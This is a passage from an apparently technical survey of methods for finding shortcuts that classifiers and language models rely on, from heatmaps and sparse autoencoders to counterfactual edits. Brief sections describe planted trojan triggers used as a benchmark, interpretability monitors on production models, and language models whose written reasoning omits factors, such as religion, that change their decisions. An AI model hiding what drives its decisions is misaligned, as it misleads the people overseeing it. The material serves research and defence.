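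A cell can add to the correlation because both models rank it unexpectedly high or because both rank it unexpectedly low, so a bright cell in the heatmap isn't necessarily one that the tested model uses. The method also requires labels for the suspected cue, so it locates only shortcuts that someone already suspects. The researchers suggest using slice discovery first to propose candidates.

Some newer methods work well when a planted cue has a clear location. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies classifiers that use both images and text, and measures how much each contributes. Planting a hospital marker in X-ray images made the image the main influence instead of the text. The method flagged every planted image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms on the shortcut-free inputs tested. It compares each input with a reference set, so a tester needs a reasonable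 idea of what is normal.

### What a heatmap can support

Heatmaps are most useful when the suspected cue has a definite location, such as a tag or a border. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing them on inputs that contain the cue, for the class associated with it. If a tag is associated with "pre-puberty", a heatmap for another class may not reveal it. Because heatmaps can produce false alarms, it also helps to compare them with heatmaps from a model trained on data where the tag and the label are unrelated. If the tag is bright only in the original model's heatmaps, it is a strong candidate for a shortcut.

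To find a localised cue that nobody suspects, a tester needs to group the heatmaps of many inputs, some of which contain the cue. This worked for the aeroplane borders. Heatmaps that look right are only weak evidence that a model has no shortcut, since the sample may not include the cue and the people viewing the heatmaps may not recognise it.

Diffuse cues such as blur, colour and staining are harder to find with a heatmap, because it shows which region the model used but not which property of that region. If a heatmap highlights a bird, the model may be using the bird's shape, its colour or the sharpness of the photograph. Dividing images into segments and looking for recurring ones doesn't solve this. When Adebayo and colleagues tried it, the software separated the hospital tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of examples, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. A tester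 who suspects blur will learn more by sharpening the background and checking whether the model's answer changes.

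## Extracting interpretable features from inside the model

Researchers can identify which property of an input a model uses, and not just where that property appears, by examining the values the model computes between input and output. An interpretable feature is a neuron, direction or component inside the model whose activity a person can describe in words, such as "responds to water". If a bird classifier's answer depends on that feature, water is a possible shortcut, even if nobody had suspected it.

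A direction combines several neurons by giving each a fixed weight, and its activity is the weighted sum of their outputs. If two neurons output 2 and 1, a direction with weights 0.8 and 0.6 has an activity of 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. A layer with 1,000 neurons has an unlimited number of directions, so every method needs a way to choose which ones to show a person.

### Features from a robust network

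Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, take the features from a second network instead of the one under test. They trained this network to resist adversarial attacks by minimising

E[ max<sub>‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ρ</sub> loss(*h*(*x*′), *y*) ]

For each picture *x* with label *y*, training first looks for the small change, of size at most ρ = 3, that raises the network *h*'s loss the most. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed picture *x*′. A change of size 3, spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, alters each value by about 0.008, or two of the 255 brightness steps.

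Training a network to ignore changes too small for people to see makes its neurons easier to interpret. In an ordinary network, such changes can activate a neuron strongly, so pictures altered to activate the neuron often look like noise. In a robust network, the alteration has to be visible, and it often resembles a real object.

Singla and colleagues' tool, Barlow, uses these neurons to describe where the tested model fails:

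1. Run the robust network on every picture and record the activity of the neurons just before its final layer.
2. Take all the pictures with one true label, or all those with one predicted label, and mark the ones that the tested model gets wrong.
3. Keep the 20 neurons with the most mutual information with the mistakes, meaning those whose activity most reduces the uncertainty about whether the model is wrong.
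4. Fit a decision tree with at most three levels of splits, such as "activity below 0.36", to separate mistakes from correct answers.
5. Show a person what activates the neurons used in the tree.

In the last step, the person sees the six pictures that activate the neuron most, a heatmap for each, and a copy of each altered to activate the neuron more. The altered copies help when the heatmaps are ambiguous. For one neuron, the heatmaps marked a monkey's body, tail and face in different pictures, but the altered copies exaggerated the limbs and tail.

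An ordinary ImageNet classifier got 30.9% of purse pictures wrong. The Barlow tool found a neuron that responded to buckles. Purse pictures that activated it weakly had an error rate of 41.8% and accounted for 64% of the mistakes on purses, which implies an error rate of about 21% on the rest. For monasteries, the feature was greenery, and when the pictures were split by its activity, one group had an error rate 24.8 percentage points above the class average.

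The purse tree would look useless if scored by accuracy, the usual measure, because neither branch has an error rate above 50% and the tree would therefore predict "correct" for every picture. Singla and colleagues instead multiply each branch's error rate by its share of all mistakes and add the results. For purses, this gives 0.418 × 0.641 + 0.210 × 0.359 = 0.343, compared with 0.309 without a split. The increase is small because many mistakes also occur on purses with buckles.

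A person still has to decide whether the feature is a shortcut. A buckle is part of a purse, so the model may just be giving the buckle too much weight, but greenery is not part of a monastery. In a study with 14 machine learning practitioners, all could describe the features for at least one of the two groups of pictures they examined, and ten could do so for both. One noticed that a feature used to explain errors on seat belts seemed to detect hair. Other features were harder to name because they responded to two things, such as sky and wires.

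Barlow's results are correlations. The neurons belong to the robust network, so the tested model may not compute anything similar. Because the search picks the best split from many, the difference in error rates may be smaller on new pictures. Barlow may also miss subtle cues, since a network trained to ignore small changes probably has no neuron for the JPEG compression settings that served as a shortcut in Stojnić and colleagues' experiment.

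### A final layer with few connections

Features taken from the tested model itself are closer to what it uses. Many classifiers end with a weighted sum. A common ImageNet network computes 2,048 numbers for each picture, and its final layer has a separate weight for each number in each of 1,000 classes, or about two million weights.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, keep the 2,048 features and replace only the final layer. They fit the new weights β with a method called the elastic net, which in its simplest form minimises

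(1/2*N*) ‖*X*β + β<sub>0</sub> − *y*‖² + λ[ ½(1 − α)‖β‖<sub>2</sub>² + α‖β‖<sub>1</sub> ]

The first part is the error over *N* examples, where *X* holds the features, *y* the right answers and β<sub>0</sub> a constant. The second part penalises large weights, using their squares and their absolute values. The absolute values make many weights exactly zero. If α = 1, λ = 0.1, and the features are standardised and uncorrelated with each other, each weight is the feature's correlation with the answer, moved 0.1 towards zero. A correlation of 0.30 gives a weight of 0.20, while one of 0.05 gives a weight of 0, which removes the feature.

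A higher λ leaves fewer features but may lower accuracy. Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best. On ImageNet, this left 20 to 30 features per class and lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%. Accuracy fell further on a dataset of ten kinds of scene, from 83.3% to 77.4%.

A person who inspects the ten features with the largest weights for each class sees most of what the sparse layer uses. On ImageNet, that layer was 69.8% accurate with only those ten weights per class and 10.8% accurate without them. Inspecting the original layer in the same way would have been less informative, because it was 58.5% accurate with only its top ten weights per class and still 55.2% accurate without them.

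Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could predict the model's behaviour. They showed annotators five features for an unnamed class and asked which of three pictures the model would most strongly assign to it. Annotators were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the original one, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

With this method, Wong and colleagues found that developers had reversed a shortcut in a model instead of removing it. Toxic-BERT, a classifier of online comments, had treated mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. Its successor, Debiased-BERT, was meant to fix this. With a sparse final layer, words for such groups no longer appeared among the signs of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the words shown for features that counted against toxicity. Wong and colleagues then added "christianity" to the end of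 comments that the model had correctly called toxic. This changed the answer to non-toxic 74.4% of the time with the sparse final layer and 62.2% of the time with the original one.

Image features are harder to name than text features because a picture has no words to list. Pictures from one class also share many properties, so it is hard to tell which of them activate a feature. Wong and colleagues therefore showed annotators pictures from two classes that activated the same feature and asked what the pictures had in common. The answers included a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". Adding one of these to other pictures could change the sparse model's prediction to the corresponding class.

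Features can also explain individual mistakes. For over 30% of the sparse model's ImageNet mistakes, setting a single feature to zero corrected the answer. In most of these cases, people could recognise the pattern that misled the model. Annotators who didn't know the labels thought the feature behind the wrong answer matched the picture 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a random feature.

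Inspecting the sparse model could miss a shortcut that the original final layer uses, because annotators judged a smaller share of the sparse model's recognisable patterns to be spurious. The sparse model can also use a shortcut that the original doesn't, so the extra test on the original version of Debiased-BERT was important.

### Synthesising images that trigger a feature

The methods so far need data that contain the cue. Feature synthesis instead creates an input that activates a chosen neuron or output. In its simplest form, a program starts from a blank or random picture *x* and repeatedly applies

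*x* ← *x* + η × ∂*a*/∂*x*

where *a* is the activity to increase and η is a small step size. The small bird network described earlier has the score *s* + 3*g*, where *s* stands for the shape and *g* for the background. Starting from zero with η = 0.1, each step adds 0.1 to the shape and 0.3 to the background. The result contains three times as much water as bird, which reveals the shortcut without a single test picture.

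In real networks, the result is often hard to recognise. Wong and colleagues, for example, mainly used adversarially trained networks to illustrate their features because the pictures from standard networks were difficult to interpret.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, point out that interpretability tools have found comparatively few previously unknown bugs. They suggest this is partly because the tools depend on a particular dataset, which may not contain what triggers the bug. To compare tools, they planted 12 faults called trojans, of three types, in image networks. A trojan makes the network give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger is present, such as labeling any picture that contains a certain sticker "goldfish". A tool is useful if it helps people identify the trigger.

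*Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, 2024) first tests 16 attribution methods, which produce heatmaps. Even on pictures that contained the trigger, most methods identified it no better than an edge detector, which outlines objects without using the network. This seems to conflict with Adebayo and colleagues' finding that most methods highlighted a planted background, but Casper's comparison is stricter because the edge detector shows how well a map can do just by highlighting whatever stands out.

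Feature synthesis worked better. The two most useful of the seven such methods in the benchmark were new techniques that use a model's internal representations to make adversarial patterns people can recognise. However, no method helped people choose the right trigger in more than 50% of multiple-choice questions with eight options. Guessing would give 12.5%, so the tools clearly help, but a tester looking for an unknown shortcut has no list to choose from and would probably recognise fewer triggers.

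### Sparse autoencoders

For language models, researchers have put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders. Anthropic (2023) explained that they were needed because individual neurons did not seem to be a natural unit for people to understand, as many responded to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that overlaps with others.

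A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover those directions. Its input is the list of numbers *x* that one part of the model produces. In a common form, the encoder calculates how active each feature is, and the decoder rebuilds *x* from the active features:

*f* = max(0, *W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *f*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*

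Training adjusts the weights *W*, the directions *v*, and the constants *b* and *c* to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so the autoencoder tends to reconstruct each input from few features. Each direction has length 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the activities tiny and the directions long.

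Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three concepts (water, beaks and grass) along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron has the same output for a beak as for grass, so its output alone can't distinguish them. The encoder's weights are the same three directions, with *b* = 0, *c* = −0.1 and λ = 0.2.

| Picture contains | Neurons | Water | Beak | Grass | Reconstruction | Loss |
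|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | (2, 0) | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | (1.9, 0) | 0.39 |
| Beak | (−1, 1.73) | 0 | 1.9 | 0 | (−0.95, 1.65) | 0.39 |
| Water and beak | (1, 1.73) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | (0.45, 0.78) | 1.57 |

In the first two rows, the autoencoder finds the right concept. It gives 1.9 instead of 2 because, with the penalty, a slight underestimate has a lower loss than an exact reconstruction, which would have a loss of 0.40. In the last row, both features are less than half as strong as they should be because the two directions partly cancel. Sparse autoencoders therefore work best when few of the overlapping concepts occur together.

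Training produces only numbers and directions, so a person or program has to name each feature by reading the inputs on which it is most active and checking how the model's output changes when the feature is removed.

The part of *x* that the autoencoder fails to rebuild can contain information that the model uses. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing a language model's activity at one layer with a reconstruction from the best autoencoders of the time. The model usually predicted text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate relies on extrapolation, but it shows why a reconstruction error that looks small can matter.

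### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find and remove a shortcut. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. Gender and profession therefore predicted the label equally well, and the classifier could not learn from the training data which one it should use.

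The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues had trained sparse autoencoders on several parts of each of its layers, with 64 times as many features as each part had numbers. The reconstructions missed 1% to 15% of the variance. Their method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's loss on the training data, and keep the features with large effects.
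2. Have a person inspect each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, train the edited classifier further on the same data.

The exact effect of a feature is the loss with the feature set to zero, minus the ordinary loss. Measuring this separately for every feature would take too long, so a program estimates it from the gradient:

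effect ≈ (0 − *f*) × ∂(loss)/∂*f*

If a feature has an activity of 2 and the slope is −0.3, removing the feature would raise the loss by an estimated (0 − 2) × (−0.3) = 0.6. This estimate is gradient times input applied inside the model, with the sign reversed. To improve accuracy, Marks and colleagues took the slope at ten points between the feature's activity and zero, as in integrated gradients.

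The first step left 67 features. For each one, the researchers read passages that strongly activated it, taken from a general text collection, and looked at which words changed most in probability when the feature was removed. They judged 55 of the 67 to be irrelevant. One of these promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The table's gender column gives the share of answers that matched the profession paired with the person's gender in training. A score of 50% would mean the answers no longer followed gender.

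| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

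Removing the features raised worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 76.0%, and further training raised it to 89.0%, close to the 91.9% of a classifier trained on data in which gender and profession were independent. The answers correlated even less with gender after the further training, although that training used the same one-sided data and could have brought the shortcut back.

Selecting features by human judgement worked at least as well as selecting them using labels. Removing the 55 features that most affected gender predictions on the balanced data gave the same average accuracy as SHIFT but a lower worst-group score. Concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a text by its similarity to a set of named concepts, performed worse than SHIFT.

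In this experiment, the researchers judged the features themselves and already knew that gender was the confounder. SHIFT doesn't require that knowledge, but someone without it might not have picked the same 55 features. Gender is also an easy theme to recognise. The experiment covers only one task and one very small model, so it doesn't show how many features a person would have to read in a large model.

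The comparison with neurons is also less conclusive than it looks. Marks and colleagues found essentially none of the neurons interpretable, so they used balanced data instead of human judgment to choose 55 to remove. But removing 55 neurons may be a much smaller change than removing 55 features. In another experiment with the same model, on subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the behaviour, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons.

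### Are single neurons enough?

Several papers from 2026 argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. If a model's neurons are interpretable, a tester doesn't have to train an autoencoder or worry about what it fails to reconstruct. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which process each word position separately, are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. In Marks and colleagues' result on verbs, by contrast, explanations needed many more neurons than autoencoder features.

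Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the main evidence for superposition. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "neuron poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. By contrast, Cammarata reports that Anthropic's 2023 work on a small one-layer model gave the median neuron an interpretability score of 0 out of 14.

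Cammarata explains most of the apparent mixtures as neurons that began by detecting one concept and expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters in a row. Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated functions. Cammarata presents the 90% figure as a rough guide. It depends on what counts as one function and how much weak activity the audit includes.

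*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in more detail. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of its many subnetworks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen subnetworks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a second model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The second model was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison because random text rarely resembles what activates a particular neuron. In a harder test, simulating a neuron's strong activity from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

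Part of the disagreement is about whether to describe a neuron by its inputs or by its effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active both for a password-cracking program and for the author of a Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron promoted the word "John", which begins the program's name, John the Ripper, and is also the evangelist's name. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one meaning.

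They read these contributions with the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The lens averages gradients over many text positions, and some noisy positions can corrupt the average, so the readout is another possible source of labeling errors.

Readable neurons don't help a tester much if there are too many to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models using Tigges and colleagues' limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token to stay within that limit fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At 30 seconds per neuron, a person would need almost 2,400 hours to read the neurons for one token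 in the largest model.

A tester looking for a shortcut would have to examine far fewer neurons, because a first step like SHIFT's selects those that most affect a particular decision. Programs can also write the neurons' descriptions. The number of neurons that carry the shortcut matters more. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent concepts related to the fact. If gender is spread out in the same way, removing it could require finding hundreds of neurons that each contribute a little. Repeating SHIFT with neurons in a newer model, and with judges who don't know the confounding factor, would be a more direct test than counting again how many neurons represent a single concept.

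### Probes and the turn to practical tools

A probe is a much simpler alternative to a sparse autoencoder. It is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, trained on labelled examples to detect one concept from a model's internal activity. Probes have an advantage in detecting a known concept because training can fit whatever direction best separates the examples, while a sparse autoencoder provides a fixed set of directions learned without reference to the task.

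Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and, in 2025, moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team said it would now work directly on important safety problems and measure progress by experiment. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

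These comparisons are less damaging when searching for unknown shortcuts. Someone has to suspect gender before collecting labels for a gender probe, and the probe would then show that the model represents gender, but not that the profession classifier uses it. SHIFT starts from the features that affect the answer, and a person then interprets them. Shone and Dunlap also found neurons useful for this more open search. Comparing a finetuned model's neurons with those of the original model helped an auditor find behaviours hidden by the finetuning.

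Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were improving. Anthropic uses such tools in monitors for its production models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

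Lindsey's point that newer language models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning also applies to shortcuts. A model's output may reveal less about how it reached an answer, so inspecting its internal activity becomes more important, even if the explanation is incomplete. Wong and colleagues found the reversed shortcut in Debiased-BERT without explaining how the model computed its features. Marks and colleagues improved the profession classifier even though their autoencoders left part of its activity unexplained.

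### Choosing a method

A tester's choice of method depends first on their access to the model. Barlow needs only the tested model's predictions, so it can work on a commercial image classifier. The other methods need some of the model's internal values, and usually its gradients or weights.

| Method | What it needs | What a person reads | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust features (Barlow) | Labelled pictures, the model's answers and a robust network | The few neurons in each class's decision tree | Subtle cues that the robust network ignores |
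| Sparse final layer | The values before the final layer, and data to refit it | 20 to 30 features per ImageNet class | Shortcuts that only the original layer uses |
| Feature synthesis | Usually gradients, but no data with the cue | A few synthetic images per feature or class | Cues that people don't recognise in the images |
| Sparse autoencoder with SHIFT | Internal values, gradients and a trained autoencoder | 67 features in the profession experiment | Whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild |
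| Single neurons | Internal values and weights | From a few neurons to thousands, often with automatic descriptions | Cues spread thinly over many neurons |

The amount of manual work depends on how many classes a tester wants to cover. Checking 20 to 30 features for one class is manageable, but covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes means checking 20,000 to 30,000 links between features and classes. Many classes share features, so a person has at most 2,048 to name, but would still have to judge each link separately. Water, for example, is relevant to "lake" but probably a shortcut for "snorkel". Training an autoencoder also takes a lot of compute, but developers only have to do it once per model, and they need much less if someone has already published suitable autoencoders for that model.

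A tester who wrongly labels a feature irrelevant may remove something the task needs, while one who mistakes a shortcut for a relevant feature will leave it in place. The examples that activate a feature most strongly can be misleading on their own. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that seemed to have unrelated functions until closer inspection showed that it often predicted the word "boat". The labelling tool had used only the text before each activation. It is safer to check both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output, and then test the label by using it to predict the feature's activity on new examples.

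An autoencoder trained on general text is unlikely to learn features for concepts that rarely appear in it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) addresses this with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts, and applies one to the same kind of profession classifier that Marks and colleagues used. A tester can also estimate the error term's effect on the answer in the same way as a feature's. If the effect is large, the list of readable features omits something the model relies on.

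## Confirming that the model uses the feature

A failing topic, a heatmap or an interpretable feature can suggest that a model uses a shortcut. To confirm this, a tester adds or removes the suspected feature while keeping the correct answer, and as far as possible everything else, the same. If these counterfactual edits consistently change the model's output, the model relies on the feature.

A correlation in the data can't show whether the model uses the feature. The small bird network described earlier has the score *s* + 3*g*, for shape *s* and background *g*, but a second network could have the score 3*s* + *g*. Both networks are right about every waterbird on water and every landbird on land, so the background matches their answers perfectly on those pictures. If we replace the water behind a waterbird with land, the first network's score falls from 4 to −2 and its answer changes to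 "landbird", while the second network's score falls from 4 to 2 and its answer is still "waterbird".

The second network does use the background a little. With the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, its confidence in "waterbird" falls from 98% to 88%. A tester who counts only changed answers would miss this, so it is better to record probabilities when the model provides them.

Lapuschkin and colleagues made this kind of edit by hand when they pasted a source tag onto a picture of a Ferrari. Newer systems propose the features, write the edits and run the statistics automatically.

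### Turning suspected cues into rules

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a program that finds candidate shortcuts in text data and tests whether a trained model uses them. The main experiment uses BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MultiNLI, a dataset that labels each pair of sentences "entailment" (the second follows from the first), "contradiction" or "neutral".

The program gives GPT-4o small batches of sentence pairs without their labels and prompts it to find surface patterns that the task doesn't require. For each pattern, GPT-4o writes a description and a short Python rule that returns true or false for any pair. One rule returns true if the second sentence contains a word from a list that includes "never", "no" and "not". Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks each rule against its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. A rule always gives the same result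 for the same pair, so the program can use it to count the pattern in the data and later to check that an edit has removed it.

From 5,000 sentence pairs, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, of which 172 remained after the program had discarded duplicates and broken rules. The program measures how strongly a rule goes with a label by the odds ratio:

odds ratio = (odds that the rule is true for pairs with the label) ÷ (odds that it is true for other pairs)

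The negation rule was true for 31.6% of contradictions, which gives odds of 0.316/0.684, or 0.46. The published figures imply that it was true for about 14% of the other pairs, or odds of about 0.16. The odds ratio is therefore roughly 2.8, close to the reported 2.86.

With 172 rules and three labels, there are 516 possible associations. If none were real, a 5% significance threshold would still let through about 26. The program calculates a p-value for each one with Fisher's exact test, which asks how often chance alone would produce an association at least as strong. It then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. This sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which

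*p*<sub>k</sub> ≤ 0.05 × *k*/516

and accepts the first *k* associations. The limit is about 0.0001 for the smallest p-value and 0.0039 for the fortieth. The aim is to keep the expected share of false associations among the accepted ones below 5%.

The program does this on 70% of the examples and tests the surviving associations again on the other 30%, so a pattern that fitted the first part by luck will probably fail. It then ranks those that pass by strength, frequency and how well they predict the label, and keeps the top ten.

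### What the edits showed for BERT and RoBERTa

Before making any edits, the program checks whether the model predicts the associated label unusually often on pairs where the rule is true but that label is wrong. All ten patterns passed this screen for both models, but the edits later confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Because the screen compares different sentence pairs, the ones with the pattern may mislead a model for some other reason.

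An edit compares each pair with an altered version of itself. GPT-4o makes a small change intended to remove the pattern, and the rule confirms that the pattern has gone. Qwen3-32B then labels the new pair without being told the original label. If the two labels differ, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. For each accepted edit, the program calculates

Δ*p* = *p*(label | edited pair) − *p*(label | original pair)

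where *p* is the probability that the tested model gives to the label associated with the pattern. The program counts the pattern as used if the average drop is more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. The t-test divides the average change by its standard error, which shrinks as the number of pairs grows.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average change (points) | Used by |
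|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Over half the shorter sentence's length in shared words | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Both |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "Never", "nothing" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Both |
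| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| "There", "is" or similar in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
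| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The changes appear to be from BERT, because RoBERTa's changes were below 3 points for the three patterns that only BERT used. The nine confirmed patterns represent fewer than nine separate shortcuts, because three measure word overlap in slightly different ways, five involve negation or absolute words, and one concerns length.

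Ravuru and Srivastava use the last row to show that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee reliance. The general point is right, but this pattern is weak evidence for it because BERT may well use the pattern. Removing it lowered the probability by more than removing two of the patterns that counted as used. But the test had only 27 distinct pairs, and the paper puts its power at 0.34, so it would detect an effect of the observed size only about a third of the time. At the 0.01 threshold, a tester would need roughly 120 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it. The pattern was also so rare that its odds ratio of 10 seems to rest on about six pairs in the held-out part, five of them contradictions.

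A better example is the pattern with "there" or "is" in the first sentence and "no" or "none" in the second. Its odds ratio was 5.39, but removing it from 78 pairs left RoBERTa's average probability almost unchanged (t = −0.11), while BERT's fell by 6.8 points. Both models had learned from the same data, so the correlation alone could not have revealed this difference.

### When the words are the task

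Ravuru and Srivastava also tried the program on film reviews, where it should find no shortcuts. Words such as "terrible" and "superb" are associated with the label because they express the opinion that the model has to detect. The program found ten strongly associated patterns in each of two datasets, SST-2 and IMDB. Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns occurred often enough to test, and none counted as used by the model. The average changes were −0.26 points for SST-2 and −0.67 points for IMDB.

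This is a useful check against false alarms, but it shows only that the model doesn't need the word "terrible", not that the model ignores it. The edit has to leave the review negative, so other words must still express the opinion, and IMDB reviews in the experiment averaged 231 tokens. The result also comes from one trained copy of BERT.

On CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic comments, the program by contrast found ten patterns, and both models used all of them. Six contained words for groups such as Muslims or Black people, and these words are plausible shortcuts. But the largest effect, a drop of about 67 points for BERT, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". An insult is a reasonable sign of toxicity, so relying on it isn't necessarily a shortcut.

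### Testing a language model's decisions

Many language models write out their reasoning before they give a decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) look for factors that change the decision but don't appear as a justification in the written reasoning. Their program needs only the model's replies, so it also works on commercial models. They tested six models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. They call any systematic effect of a factor a bias, whether or not it is unfair.

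The program works as follows:

1. It sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and shows three from each to OpenAI's o3, which proposes factors that might influence a decision. The o3 model doesn't see the tested model's replies.
2. For each factor, GPT-4.1-mini writes two versions of an application, one with more of the factor and one with less. GPT-5.2 then judges a sample of these pairs, and the program drops the factor if too many pairs differ in other ways that matter.
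3. It drops factors that the tested model already cites in more than 30% of its ordinary replies.
4. It gives the tested model both versions of 200 applications and records where the decision flips. It then adds more applications in stages.
5. At each stage, it drops factors that the reasoning cites in more than 30% of the flipped cases, and tests the rest for a consistent direction.

Across 2,500 inputs, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one case, a professor with a debt-to-income ratio of 53.6% wanted to borrow $3,918 for a holiday. The model rejected the application, citing the debt, when the professor was a practising Christian, but approved it when the professor was a practising Hindu, on the grounds that a good credit score and a small loan outweighed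 the debt. Neither reply cited religion as a reason.

### McNemar's test

A single flipped pair proves little, because the tested models choose their words partly at random and may decide differently when they see the same application twice. McNemar's test separates a consistent effect from such noise. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which the model approves only the minority-religion version, and *c* the number in which it approves only the majority-religion version. If religion made no difference, a flip would be equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is

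(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Pairs with the same decision in both versions don't enter the formula.

Suppose, as an illustration chosen to match the 3.7-point effect, that 224 of 2,500 pairs flip in favour of the minority religion and 131 flip the other way. The effect is (224 − 131)/2,500, or 3.7 points, and the statistic is 93²/355, or about 24.4. Without a real effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. A value of 24.4 has a p-value of about 8 × 10⁻⁷, close to the 9.15 × 10⁻⁷ that Arcuschin and colleagues report.

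In this illustration, the decision flips in 14.2% of pairs, but most of the flips cancel out. Of the 224 flips that favour the minority religion, perhaps 131 would have happened even if religion had no effect. So we can't tell from reading the pair about the professor whether religion changed that decision.

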